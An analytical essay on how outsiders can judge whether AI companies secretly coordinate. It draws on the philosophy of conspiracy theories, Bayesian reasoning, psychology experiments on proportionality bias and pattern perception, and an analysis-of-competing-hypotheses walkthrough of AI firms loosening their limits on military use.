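Generalism is the view that conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before anyone examines a specific one. Particularism is the view that each must be judged on its own evidence. Boudry calls particularism the dominant view among philosophers, though he argues for suspicion himself. Keeley is somewhere in between. He lists several typical features of unwarranted theories, including sinister aims and a reliance on errant data, but admits that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair had all of them too.

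If Alder and Birch opened their files, a generalist and a particularist would read the same emails and probably reach the same conclusion about whether there was a secret agreement. While the files are closed, the generalist advises rejecting the claim that there was one, and the particularist advises judging it on the very little evidence available.

Pigden gives the example of George II, who delayed naming a prime minister when he became king of Great Britain in 1727. During the delay, rival factions in Parliament tried to win his favor by voting him a much larger income. Someone close to the king, probably the queen, may have planned this. He may instead have been undecided, and someone saw how to profit from it, or he may just have taken a long time and got lucky. Pigden sees no reason to presume against the plan, and says we would need memoranda or witnesses to choose between these explanations.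 Someone who has to forecast next year's testing policy can't wait indefinitely for such evidence, as a historian can.

In Bayesian terms, particularism is good advice about the likelihood ratio but offers little guidance on the prior. Without evidence, the particularist needs a base rate as much as the generalist does. The generalist's mistake is to estimate it from a bad reference class, or set of comparable cases. "All conspiracy theories" is a bad class because it includes faked moon landings and alien autopsies. For Alder and Birch, a better class would be pairs of close rivals with regular contact and a shared interest in the outcome. The rate of secret agreements in that class could be well above the share of popular conspiracy theories that turn out to be true, and still be low.

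Keeley's argument also loses much of its force when nobody has been able to look. Suppose the prior probability of a secret agreement is 20%, and a regulator, a newspaper and a court each look into it separately and find nothing:

| What the three investigators could do | Probability of an agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Each had a 50% chance of finding a real agreement | 3% |
| The same, but each also had a 10% chance of being in on it | 4% |
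| None saw internal messages, so each had a 5% chance | 18% |

The second row is what a committed believer might suggest, and it barely helps. The third row is closer to the usual situation in AI, where investigators who find nothing have often seen little more than the public has. Before we count finding nothing as evidence, we should ask what each investigator would have found if the agreement had been real.

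If the public dismisses every allegation that lacks documents, whoever holds the documents has a good reason to withhold them. But treating confidential files as grounds for suspicion makes nearly every company and government permanently suspect, because nearly all of them have such files.

 Closed files should therefore leave an observer close to the base rate for the right reference class, which is neither zero nor even odds.

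### Error or malice

Hanlon's razor is the adage "never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". It is named after Robert J. Hanlon, who submitted it to a 1980 book of jokes about Murphy's law. Bernard Ingham, Margaret Thatcher's press secretary, similarly advised journalists to prefer the "cock-up theory" of government to the conspiracy theory. Pigden replies that an event can be both a conspiracy and a cock-up, as Watergate was, because people can only bungle something they were trying to do.

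The razor is useful if we read it as a claim about frequencies, that most harmful acts which could be either deliberate or mistaken are mistakes. That is plausible for harmful acts in general, but it can fail for a particular kind. Suppose an AI company leaves a safety test out of a published report 100 times, 90 by mistake and ten on purpose. Someone who always assumes a mistake will be right 90% of the time. Now suppose that one test in ten has an embarrassing result, that mistakes are spread evenly across tests, and that all the deliberate omissions are of embarrassing results. Then nine of the mistakes and all ten deliberate omissions involve embarrassing results, so an omitted test with an embarrassing result was more likely left out on purpose (ten cases out of 19).

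A series of errors that all favor the same party is suspicious for the same reason. Even then, the cause may be uneven checking. A company will quickly notice a billing error that loses it money but may not notice for years that it is overcharging customers, so the surviving errors will favor the company even if they all began as accidents. How promptly the company corrects an error once somebody points it out is usually more informative than the error itself.

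The razor also fails when people know that others use it. Someone planning a harmful act can make it look like incompetence, and a press secretary benefits when journalists assume incompetence. The choice between malice and stupidity also leaves out self-interest, which is more common in business than either. For example, Alder and Birch could agree to cut their testing without wishing anybody harm.

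### Organizations seen from outside

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and their behavior as more centralized and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see only the finished policy, so they look for one rational plan behind it, even though they know that no such plan would explain their own government's policies. Jervis did not measure how large these errors are, so an outsider can use his hypotheses to decide which way to adjust a first impression, but not by how much.

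Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes what outsiders may be missing. He explained the American decision to blockade Cuba in 1962 with three models. The first treats the government as a single rational actor that weighed its options and picked the best. In the second, large organizations follow routines that limit what leaders can choose and affect how their orders are carried out. In the third, the decision results from bargaining between officials who want different things.

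The second model is good at explaining behavior that looks senseless as strategy. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews built the launch sites in the same layout as at home and did not camouflage them, so American analysts recognized them from the air. It is simpler to suppose that the crews built the sites the way they always had than that Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles, as someone who assumed a single plan might conclude.

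Under the first model, Alder decided that three weeks of testing was best. Under the second, Alder reviews its policies every March, and somebody carried over a number from an old template. Under the third, the safety team wanted six weeks, the product team wanted one, and they settled on three. Only the first model leaves much room for Alder as a whole to have had a plan with Birch.

But a few employees of a loosely run company can still make a private agreement. Two product managers could meet for dinner and settle on three weeks without telling either chief executive. Evidence that Alder is disorganized is therefore evidence against a company-wide scheme, but hardly any evidence against a private one.

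The official account is also weaker if the decision was a compromise, because "testing has become more efficient" may have been one team's argument and not the reason the company acted. The spokesperson who wrote the sentence may never have heard about the dinner, so the account could be false without anyone having lied.

### How far to trust an official account

Alexander (2022) argues in *Bounded Distrust* that a biased source can still be informative to people who know which kinds of lies it will not tell. In his example, a liberal who distrusts Fox News sees it report a mass shooting at a stadium, with live footage. The liberal should believe the report because inventing a shooting would cause a huge scandal, while slanted coverage brings complaints from people who complain anyway.

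Alexander's example for the opposite political side is a *Washington Post* article that gave the impression that Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were friends. Most of its sentences were literally true. It mentioned that Marx had sent Lincoln letters, for instance, but omitted that presidents get thousands of letters and that there is no evidence Lincoln read Marx's. A conservative who noticed this could still believe the same newspaper's report that the 2020 election was not rigged, because every major institution had examined the election, while hardly anybody had checked the story about Marx. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, Alexander maintains that media outlets seldom make up facts and mostly mislead by choosing which true ones to mention.

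Companies and governments have similar options. Suppose that Alder did have a secret call with Birch:

| Type of account | What Alder might say | Risk to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "We have never discussed testing with Birch" | High, because one email or witness could disprove it |
| Misleading but true statement | "Our testing has become more efficient" | Lower, because every word is defensible, though the law sometimes treats half-truths as false |
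| Omission | Only that testers will now get three weeks | Lowest, unless some rule requires Alder to say more |

In American securities law, Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements about facts that matter to investors, and omissions that make a statement misleading. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Government officials can be prosecuted for lying under oath, but the penalty for a misleading press statement is usually political. Robert Armstrong, the British cabinet secretary, kept his job after admitting at the *Spycatcher* trial that he had been "economical with the truth".

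The official claims that matter most for detecting coordination are among the least risky to get wrong. Investors rarely care why a company announced something on a Tuesday, and only a few people could contradict the reason it gives. We should therefore give more weight to an official account's claims about events ("the board approved this in January") than to its claims about motives.

It also helps to ask what the speaker could have said if innocent but didn't. Mowshowitz (2022), in *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to Alexander, treats a missing direct statement as strong evidence. How strong depends on how often innocent people make such statements. Suppose a reporter asks Alder whether it discussed testing with Birch. If 70% of innocent companies would flatly deny it and only 20% of guilty ones would, the lack of a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.7. If lawyers tell everybody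 to keep quiet, so that only 30% of innocent companies and 10% of guilty ones would deny it, the lack of a denial multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. A flat denial would still favor innocence by three to one in that case.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander's core idea but thinks the unwritten rules are harder to use than Alexander suggests and have become weaker. He calls reading them an "anti-inductive" skill, meaning that a pattern may stop working once people rely on it. If reporters start treating every flat denial as proof of innocence, guilty companies will have more to gain from issuing one. It therefore makes sense to keep checking old denials against documents that come out later. It also makes sense to keep separate records for different kinds of claim, because a company that exaggerates its products' abilities would not necessarily lie about a meeting.

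Too much distrust also does harm. Habryka (2025) argues in *Paranoia* that decisions in many areas have worsened even though people have more information, and compares the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if outsiders disbelieve all official accounts equally, an honest company gains nothing by explaining itself in detail. Outsiders can give it a reason to do so by believing detailed, checkable accounts more than vague ones. If Alder is innocent, it could show an auditor the minutes in which the three-week figure first appeared and its messages to Birch from the same months.

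## Experiments on why people see design in large events

Outsiders who can't see a company's files have to estimate how plausible a hidden agreement is, and psychologists have studied what raises such estimates. The best-known possible cause is proportionality bias, the tendency to expect a large event to have a large or deliberate cause. It might explain why many people find it hard to believe that one unremarkable man killed President John F. Kennedy. Most of the experiments linking this bias to belief in conspiracies involve the shooting of a president, or an attempt at it.

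### The president lives or dies

In 1979, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques showed people one of two headlines about an invented president, in which a gunman either missed him or killed him. Readers thought a conspiracy more likely when the president died. But in the doctoral thesis *Measurement Issues and the Role of Cognitive Biases in Conspiracist Ideation*, Brotherton (2013) points out that participants in follow-up studies also expected conspirators to be better than lone gunmen at killing presidents. The readers were reasoning correctly if conspirators are in fact more likely to succeed.

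*Do Assassinations Change History?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, counts 298 serious attempts on leaders worldwide since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Suppose that one attempt in five is a conspiracy, and that conspirators succeed 40% of the time and lone attackers 15%. These guesses match the overall success rate of about one in five. The probability of a conspiracy is then 40% if the leader dies and 15% if the leader survives, so people should be more suspicious after a death.

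In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella (2007) tried to separate the effect of a gunman hitting a president from the effect of the president dying. Each of their 64 participants read one of four reports, in which the bullet killed the president, hit him but he survived, missed him and he lived, or missed him but he later died of an unrelated cause. Participants then rated how likely eight statements about the event were to be true. They favored a conspiracy more when the president died, even if the bullet had missed.

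Brotherton objects that people may think a gunman who only wounds his target is less competent, and so less likely to have had help. That can't explain the fourth version, in which the gunman missed. A simpler objection is that a president's death soon after being shot at is a striking coincidence, so a careful reader might doubt that it was unrelated. Also, only about 16 people read each version.

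*Consequence-Cause Matching* (LeBoeuf and Norton, 2010), a draft of an article published in 2012, uses stories in which a third person decides how bad the consequences of an event will be. In one story, a student, Adam, loses a paper when his computer crashes the day before the deadline. In one version, his professor refuses an extension, and Adam fails the class and loses a job offer. In the other, the professor agrees and Adam starts the job as planned. Participants then chose whether the crash was caused by a virus attacking computers worldwide or by a badly installed cooling fan. The professor's decision has nothing to do with what broke the computer, but more people blamed the virus when Adam lost the job than when he got it.

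In the assassination story, a British newspaper criticizes the dead president of a small country, and people there attack British targets in response. The British prime minister either reacts aggressively and starts a world war or calms everybody down.

| Story | Participants | Large cause on offer | Chose it after a large consequence | Chose it after a small consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's computer | 129 | A worldwide virus, not a faulty fan | 73% | 56% |
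| Invented president | 74 | A conspiracy in his own government, not a lone gunman | 76% | 54% |
| Kennedy, whose death did or did not prolong the Vietnam War | 224 | A conspiracy | 75% | 64% |
| Disease in a zoo | 130 | A newly arrived bear, not a newly arrived rabbit | 36% | 20% |

A fifth story used good and bad consequences instead of large and small ones. A man argues with his wife, stops to buy her flowers, and arrives at work 25 minutes late. In the version where he loses his job, 75% of participants blamed the argument for his lateness, compared with 40% in the version where he wins a promotion. People who welcome the result of a joint move by AI companies may likewise be too quick to attribute the move to good motives.

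Choosing a conspiracy was not in itself a mistake. Reason's *Shooting Down the Conspiracy Theory* describes how a US House committee concluded that Kennedy probably died as the result of one, although a scientific panel later rejected the sound recording on which the committee relied. The experiments don't depend on who was right, because they compare two groups who read about the same killing. Over half of the participants suspected a conspiracy even when the invented president's death had little effect.

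The size of the effect is very uncertain. For the invented president, the gap of 22 percentage points has a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 43 points. The p-values of the five results are also oddly close together, all between 0.03 and 0.055, around the usual threshold of 0.05 for calling a result significant. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the consequences had no influence.) Independent experiments would give five results this close together only about once in 2,000 times, even if the effect were real. This pattern was noticed after the fact, but it often arises when researchers leave out experiments that failed, which used to be normal in psychology. When psychologists repeated 100 published experiments in a project that ended in 2015, the effects were on average about half as large as in the originals.

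LeBoeuf and Norton think that people match causes to consequences because they want the world to be predictable. Before reading about Adam's computer, some students wrote about a time when events had gone exactly as expected, and others wrote about a surprise. Among those who wrote about a surprise, 44% blamed the virus when Adam lost the job and 20% when he kept it. Among those who wrote about something predictable, 43% blamed it when he lost the job and 41% when he kept it.

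The two groups barely differed when Adam lost the job. If the second group is the baseline, the surprise made people dismiss the virus when the crash had minor consequences, but did not make them more suspicious when the consequences were serious. With just over 30 people in each condition, this may be noise. If the effect is real, proportionality bias can make people overlook a secret agreement that has minor consequences, as well as see one where none exists.

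### The bomb that killed nobody, six people or 600

Brotherton tested proportionality bias with a different kind of event. He gave 102 first-year psychology students a newspaper report of a bomb under an office building in a city's financial district. Black boxes hid the name and place, as if a censor had removed them, and the police had already detained a suspect. A third of the students read that by pure chance nobody had died, a third read that six people had died, and a third read that 600 had died. The students rated statements from 1 (definitely not true) to 7 (definitely true).

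The number of deaths made no clear difference. The statement that the terrorist was part of a conspiracy with political goals got an average rating of 4.40 with no deaths, 4.15 with six and 4.64 with 600. Another statement, that somebody else had planted the bomb and framed the suspect, is closer to what people usually mean by a conspiracy theory. Its average rating fell slightly as deaths increased, from 3.97 to 3.82 to 3.70.

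The students' general beliefs mattered more. Those who agreed more with broad claims about secret plots also gave higher ratings to both statements. In Leman and Cinnirella's study, by contrast, the president's fate influenced people's answers and their existing beliefs made no difference. Brotherton checked whether existing beliefs were hiding an effect of the death toll and found that they were not.

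This null result also has weaknesses. The four statements about the cause were meant to form a single scale, but the answers to them were not consistent with one another, perhaps because one statement described the bomber as a lone madman and another described him as alone and perfectly sane. Brotherton also suggests that a bomb in an office block may seem like a big event even if nobody dies. Finally, the groups were small, which left a wide margin of error. The difference between no deaths and 600 was 0.24 points, with a margin from about −0.3 to 0.8. The result is therefore compatible with an effect as strong as the one LeBoeuf and Norton found for their invented president, which would be about 0.7 points on this scale.

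Brotherton describes one more positive result, from a 2010 experiment by Ebel-Lam and colleagues. People who read that a disease had killed many victims thought biological warfare or an unusually infectious germ was a more likely cause than did people who read that it had hospitalized a smaller number. The deaths may be real evidence about the cause, however, since dangerous germs kill more people. There seems to be no large replication or meta-analysis of the assassination experiments. Proportionality bias is probably real in some settings, but the evidence is too limited to say how much to correct for it.

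### When a large effect does point to a large cause

The size of an effect can be evidence about its cause. A crash that ruins a computer for good is some evidence of a serious virus, because serious viruses ruin computers more often than loose fans do. LeBoeuf and Norton accept this, and count the inference as an error only when people draw it from consequences unrelated to the cause. Adam's professor was equally likely to refuse an extension after a virus and after a fan failure, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

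Some effects are hard to produce without many people. If five rival AI companies raised their prices by 12% on the same morning, one manager's mistake would not explain it, and an outsider would be right to look for a cause that affected all five, though that cause could be a new tax rather than coordination.

An event's consequences are also evidence of a plot if a plotter might have wanted them, which is a problem for the Kennedy experiment. Someone who thinks that generals might have killed Kennedy to prolong the Vietnam War should become more suspicious on learning that his death did prolong it. The experiment with the invented president is a better test because a foreign prime minister decided whether there would be a war, and few plotters could have planned on that decision.

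The same fact can count for or against a conspiracy. In *Oswald evidence*, the statistician Gelman (2013) answered a reader who had learned that Lee Harvey Oswald already worked in a building on Kennedy's route before the route was chosen. Gelman wrote that this should shift the probability of a conspiracy a bit, but that even the direction depends on the model. The fact counts against a conspiracy that planted a gunman along a known route, but it may count in favor of one that recruited someone who already worked there.

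People can also easily forget how many small causes there are. Suppose there are 1,000 minor faults for every plot, and half of plots lead to disaster but only 1% of minor faults do. A plot is then 50 times as likely as a minor fault to lead to disaster. But the faults cause 20 disasters for every one that plots cause, so about 95% of disasters start with a minor fault. In the outages of November 2026, for example, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration was enough to ground flights nationwide, and officials saw no sign of an attack.

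Luck can also have large effects. Jones and Olken, in *Hit or Miss*, use the fact that chance partly decides whether an assassination attempt succeeds. They find that, on average, a lasting move toward democracy follows the assassination of an autocrat.

Suppose that one of Birch's models causes a serious accident a month after Alder and Birch both cut their safety testing. The accident makes the cuts matter more, but it is hardly evidence that the companies agreed on them, since neither company wanted an accident. The accident will also bring in investigators with the power to read internal messages, and what they find or fail to find could be very good evidence of whether the companies agreed.

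### Convincing details

Adding details to a story can make it more convincing but less probable. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda who cared deeply about discrimination. Many participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

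In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, Brotherton and French (2014) gave 24 such problems to 91 members of the public in London. In one, Patrick tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company and discovers that a popular drug is linked to heart disease. Participants estimated the chances out of 100 that a computer failure destroyed Patrick's data, that Patrick was taken off the project, and that both happened.

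Suppose the computer failure has a probability of 5% and the removal 20%. If they are unrelated, the probability of both is 1%. If the company is covering something up, one makes the other more likely, and the probability of both could be as high as 5%, but no higher, because both can happen only if the computer fails.

Participants made this error on an average of about eight of the 24 problems, and 93% made it at least once. The half who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories averaged 9.7 errors, against 6.6 for the other half. The correlation between belief and errors was 0.37 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and 0.29 in a second study of 95 students. Believers also made more errors on problems about horse races and cafés, so the subject of conspiracy did not explain their extra errors. People with higher qualifications in mathematics, statistics or psychology did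 not make reliably fewer errors.

The theory that Alder and Birch made a deal over dinner, at the request of a shared investor, is less probable than the theory that they made a deal. It could still be more probable than coincidence, because the rule that added details lower probability applies only when one claim contains the other. The rule doesn't favor innocent explanations, since added details make those less probable too.

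### Accident or intention

*Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) studied whether people who tend to see actions as deliberate are also more open to conspiracy theories. Students read 12 short sentences, such as "He set the house on fire" and "She kicked the dog", and described the picture each brought to mind. They didn't learn until they turned the page that they also had to mark each event as "on purpose" or "by accident". One student described a man with a petrol can laughing maniacally outside a burning house, but marked the event as an accident. Brotherton and French removed the clearest contradictions of this kind.

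On average, students saw 7.5 of the 12 events as deliberate. Those who saw more of them that way tended to believe more in conspiracies, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 among the 86 students in the analysis, with a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.41. A later study in the same paper also found a relationship.

The task comes from the psychologist Evelyn Rosset, who proposed that people at first interpret every action as intentional and then correct themselves if they have the time and knowledge. This tendency is called intentionality bias. Brotherton and French mention that one attempt to replicate Rosset's experiments failed. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a 2024 paper on delusions and conspiracy theories, adds that not all studies find a link between conspiracy beliefs and intentionality bias. Some instead link conspiracy beliefs to the habit of attributing feelings or intentions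 to objects. In Brotherton and French's study of 83 students, those more willing to say that a television set experiences emotions also tended to believe more in conspiracies, with a correlation of 0.39.

These studies provide less independent evidence than it appears, because Brotherton gave the bomb report, a set of conjunction problems and the 12 sentences to the same 102 students in a single session. If that group was unusual, all three results could be off in the same direction.

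The sentences are also about individuals, and reading intention into a company requires a further inference. If Jervis is right that outsiders see governments as more centralized than they are, people may make that inference easily, but these experiments did not test this.

### Patterns in coin tosses

Illusory pattern perception means seeing meaningful patterns in random data. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) showed 264 Americans ten strings of ten coin tosses, such as HTHHTTTTHH, generated by a random-number website. Participants rated each string from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined), then rated all 100 tosses together. They also rated some existing conspiracy theories and a made-up one, in which the inventor of Red Bull pays ten million euros a year to keep food inspectors quiet. People who saw more order in the coin tosses believed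 more in the existing theories (a correlation of 0.37) and in the Red Bull theory (0.44).

The first string was HTHHHHHHTH, which reads the same in both directions. In a set of ten random strings of this length, at least one will have this symmetry about 27% of the time. A participant who found the string suspicious had noticed a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Somebody who infers coordination because two AI companies released models on the same day can make the same mistake.

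In a second study, the researchers told some participants to look for patterns and told others that the tosses were random. The first group saw more patterns, with an average rating of 4.03 against 3.32, but did not believe in conspiracies more than the second group. Van Prooijen and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the instructions increased pattern perception, which was associated with belief. They acknowledge that the lack of a direct effect rules out conclusions about causes. Salim (2025), in *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al*, planned to repeat this study with 223 people, but the posted results cover only four, too few to learn anything from.

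Believing in a conspiracy theory might also lead people to see more patterns. In their fifth study, van Prooijen and colleagues found that changing how much participants believed in one conspiracy theory affected how many patterns they saw in world events. Someone who becomes convinced of one secret deal between AI companies may then start to see others.

In 2015, Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit had found no link between people's belief in conspiracies and how random they judged strings of two symbols to be. Their strings ranged from simple to complex, whereas all of van Prooijen's were random. When every string is random, a person who can't tell order from chance gets the same high score as a person who can but tends to answer "determined".

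Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, asked 723 people to look for patterns in visual noise. They used signal detection theory to measure how well people distinguish real patterns from noise separately from how readily they report one. Believers in the paranormal were worse at telling the difference and more inclined to report a pattern. The results for conspiracy beliefs were less clear, because the link with false alarms, or reports of a pattern where there was none, depended on how often real patterns appeared. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, reported the narrower finding that people who reported seeing an object in images that contained none were more likely to believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

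So seeing patterns is probably connected to believing in conspiracies, but the connection depends on the task. It is also so weak that knowing how someone rates coin tosses would hardly help us guess whether they are right about Alder and Birch.

### From students to forecasters

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, people approached in London and Americans doing paid surveys online. They spent a few minutes on each story, knew nothing beyond what it told them, and lost nothing by being wrong. LeBoeuf and Norton gave participants only two causes to choose from, which leaves out most of the explanations that an AI forecaster has to consider. A professional who follows AI companies for years will know much more, but we can only infer whether that knowledge reduces these biases or just provides more events to connect.

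Expertise does not always help. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1971 that even mathematical psychologists underestimated how much small samples vary by chance. In a 2023 review, *The role of cognitive biases in conspiracy beliefs*, Gagliardi warns that the evidence linking conspiracy beliefs to styles of thinking is mostly correlational. Gagliardi adds that people who think harder may still lack the technical knowledge to judge a theory, and that more deliberation can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes.

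*Delusion-like cognitive biases predict conspiracy theory belief* (Dolan, 2025) reports two studies linking conspiracy beliefs to jumping to conclusions and to reasoning from emotion. *Go Big or Go Hoax* (Marsh and Kleinberg, 2025), a conference paper, starts from the finding that people like explanations that cover many of the events they have seen without also implying events they haven't. A secret pact among all AI companies would do well on the first count because it could explain almost any shared move, but it should do badly on the second because it also implies meetings, messages and enforcement that nobody has observed.

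Almost all of this research tests whether people see coordination that isn't there. Imhoff and Bertlich point out in *Malfunctioning critical thinking?* that leaders and businesspeople have often coordinated in secret, but that most studies treat conspiracy theories as irrational beliefs. The questionnaires don't measure only irrational beliefs, however. One of the nine statements in van Prooijen's scale is that the US government deliberately conceals a lot of information from the public, which is true of any government that classifies documents. Agreeing with it raises a person's score, just as believing that the government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance does.

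A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it might come from someone who weighs evidence well or from someone who would have dismissed Watergate. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton found in 2011 that people who said they would have joined a conspiracy themselves were more likely to believe that others had. Remembering a time they had helped somebody made participants less willing to conspire and less inclined to believe in conspiracies. An honest forecaster could therefore underestimate how readily executives make secret deals, and a more cynical one could overestimate it.

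Forecasters could test themselves for proportionality bias with LeBoeuf and Norton's method. Half of a team would read about two companies' matching moves and a serious accident that followed by chance, and the other half would read about the same moves without the accident. If the first half gave a clearly higher probability that the companies had a secret agreement, the difference would measure the team's bias on the kind of question it has to answer.

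## Trials of methods meant to improve analysts' judgement

Intelligence analysts, like people who follow AI companies, have to use incomplete evidence to explain what secretive organizations do. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the false reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. These are written procedures that make an analyst's assumptions and alternatives explicit. Researchers have tested few of them, and most of the trials concern one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

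Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues at the agency between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he complains that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, find evidence that fits it, and stop, overlooking that most of this evidence would fit other answers too. In ACH, analysts instead score how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it.

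### ACH and the loosening of military-use limits

Four AI companies relaxed their limits on military use in a little over a year. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. On 4 November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Three days later, Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. On 4 February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

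Only one of the two November announcements was a change of policy, although their timing looks suspicious. Anthropic's November announcement was about a sales partnership. The company had already changed its rules in June, when it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence. Anyone who counts two policy changes that week is therefore starting with false evidence.

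ACH has eight steps. In step 1, analysts list the possible explanations, preferably in a group whose members think differently. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet, since a well-planned deception would leave little evidence. A full analysis of this case would include chance and tacit coordination, but three explanations are enough to show the method:

- Secret agreement: the companies privately arranged to loosen their limits.
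- Common cause: demand from the US military and rivalry with China pushed each company separately.
- Reaction: the later companies moved because a competitor already had.

In step 2, the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. In step 3, they put the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and fill it in one row at a time. Here a plus means that the item is consistent with the explanation, a minus that it is inconsistent, and a zero that it is neither:

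| Evidence | Secret agreement | Common cause | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four companies loosened their limits within 13 months | + | + | + |
| The new limits differ from company to company | − | + | 0 |
| Meta acted three days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama | − | 0 | − |
| Meta and Google said that democracies need to stay ahead in AI | 0 | + | 0 |
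| Nobody has produced a message or witness that shows a deal | − | 0 | 0 |

Working across the rows shows which items help distinguish between the explanations. Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. All four companies moving in the same direction also fits every explanation, even though it is what first made people suspicious.

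In step 4, the analysts remove such items and reconsider the wording of the explanations, which matters a lot here. A narrower version of the common-cause explanation would name the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, in which President Biden told agencies to speed up their use of advanced AI. That version would get a minus because OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their rules months earlier. The broader version has no minuses partly because it is vague.

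Step 5 is to count the minuses in each column. Secret agreement has three, reaction has one, and common cause has none, so common cause ranks first. The pluses don't count because it is easy to make a long list of facts that fit an explanation.

In step 6, the analysts ask how far the result depends on a few items. The Reuters report is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta's announcement named more than a dozen partner companies, and Meta is very unlikely to have recruited them in three days. The report may have affected only the date. The lack of messages or witnesses is also weak evidence while the companies' files are closed. If we change the marks for both items to zeros, the only minus left is the one against secret agreement, given because the new limits differ.

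That item is not strong evidence either. Companies that had made a deal might have agreed only on the direction, or varied the details to hide it. If such differences are half as probable under a secret agreement as under the other explanations, an observer who initially gave the agreement a 10% probability should lower it to about 5%. The matrix also no longer separates common cause from reaction. Both could be true, for example if military demand starts a trend and fear of losing contracts spreads it. ACH works best when the explanations exclude one another, so this combination would need its own column.

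Step 7 is to report the likelihood of every explanation, not just the favorite. Step 8 is to name future events that would change the conclusion. Internal drafts would be especially useful for this. Early Google drafts that discussed what OpenAI had done would favor reaction, while drafts that discussed only what the Pentagon wanted would favor common cause.

The companies kept moving in the same direction for a while after February 2025. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each won one of the same size in July. In September, Meta extended its exception to more American allies. But in February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's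 products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. This public split is evidence against a lasting pact, but weaker evidence about whether one existed in 2024.

### Does ACH reduce bias?

ACH is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested whether it does, using 24 employees of a large research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. (A journal republished the study in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) The participants had to explain a deadly explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The possible causes were a crew member ramming the gunpowder too hard, a static spark, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants read 60 items of evidence over four rounds. Half the participants rated each item in an ACH matrix as they went, and the other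 half rated the evidence only at the end.

In both groups, people who were more confident in an explanation tended to rate the next round of evidence as more favorable to it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH seemed to help participants who had never been analysts, whose correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. The correlations for former analysts, 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, were not clearly different.

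The benefit for beginners is less certain than the reported significance level of under 0.001 suggests. The experiment compared seven people with five, and the test treated each person's nine observations as if they had come from nine different people. The experiment also couldn't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

Later trials did not reproduce the benefit. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment used the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts and a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. It was too small to rule out a useful effect, with only about a 45% chance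 of detecting a medium-sized one. In a larger trial with 191 law students, those who had learned ACH judged a suspect's guilt much as the others did, though only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

Analysts may also have less of this bias than Heuer supposed. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets chose between explanations in a set of short problems, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each explanation. Another 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and about 15% only on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who looked only at contradictions. This last group had only nine people, and the study did not test ACH itself, but the result gives no reason to teach people to rely only on contradicting evidence.

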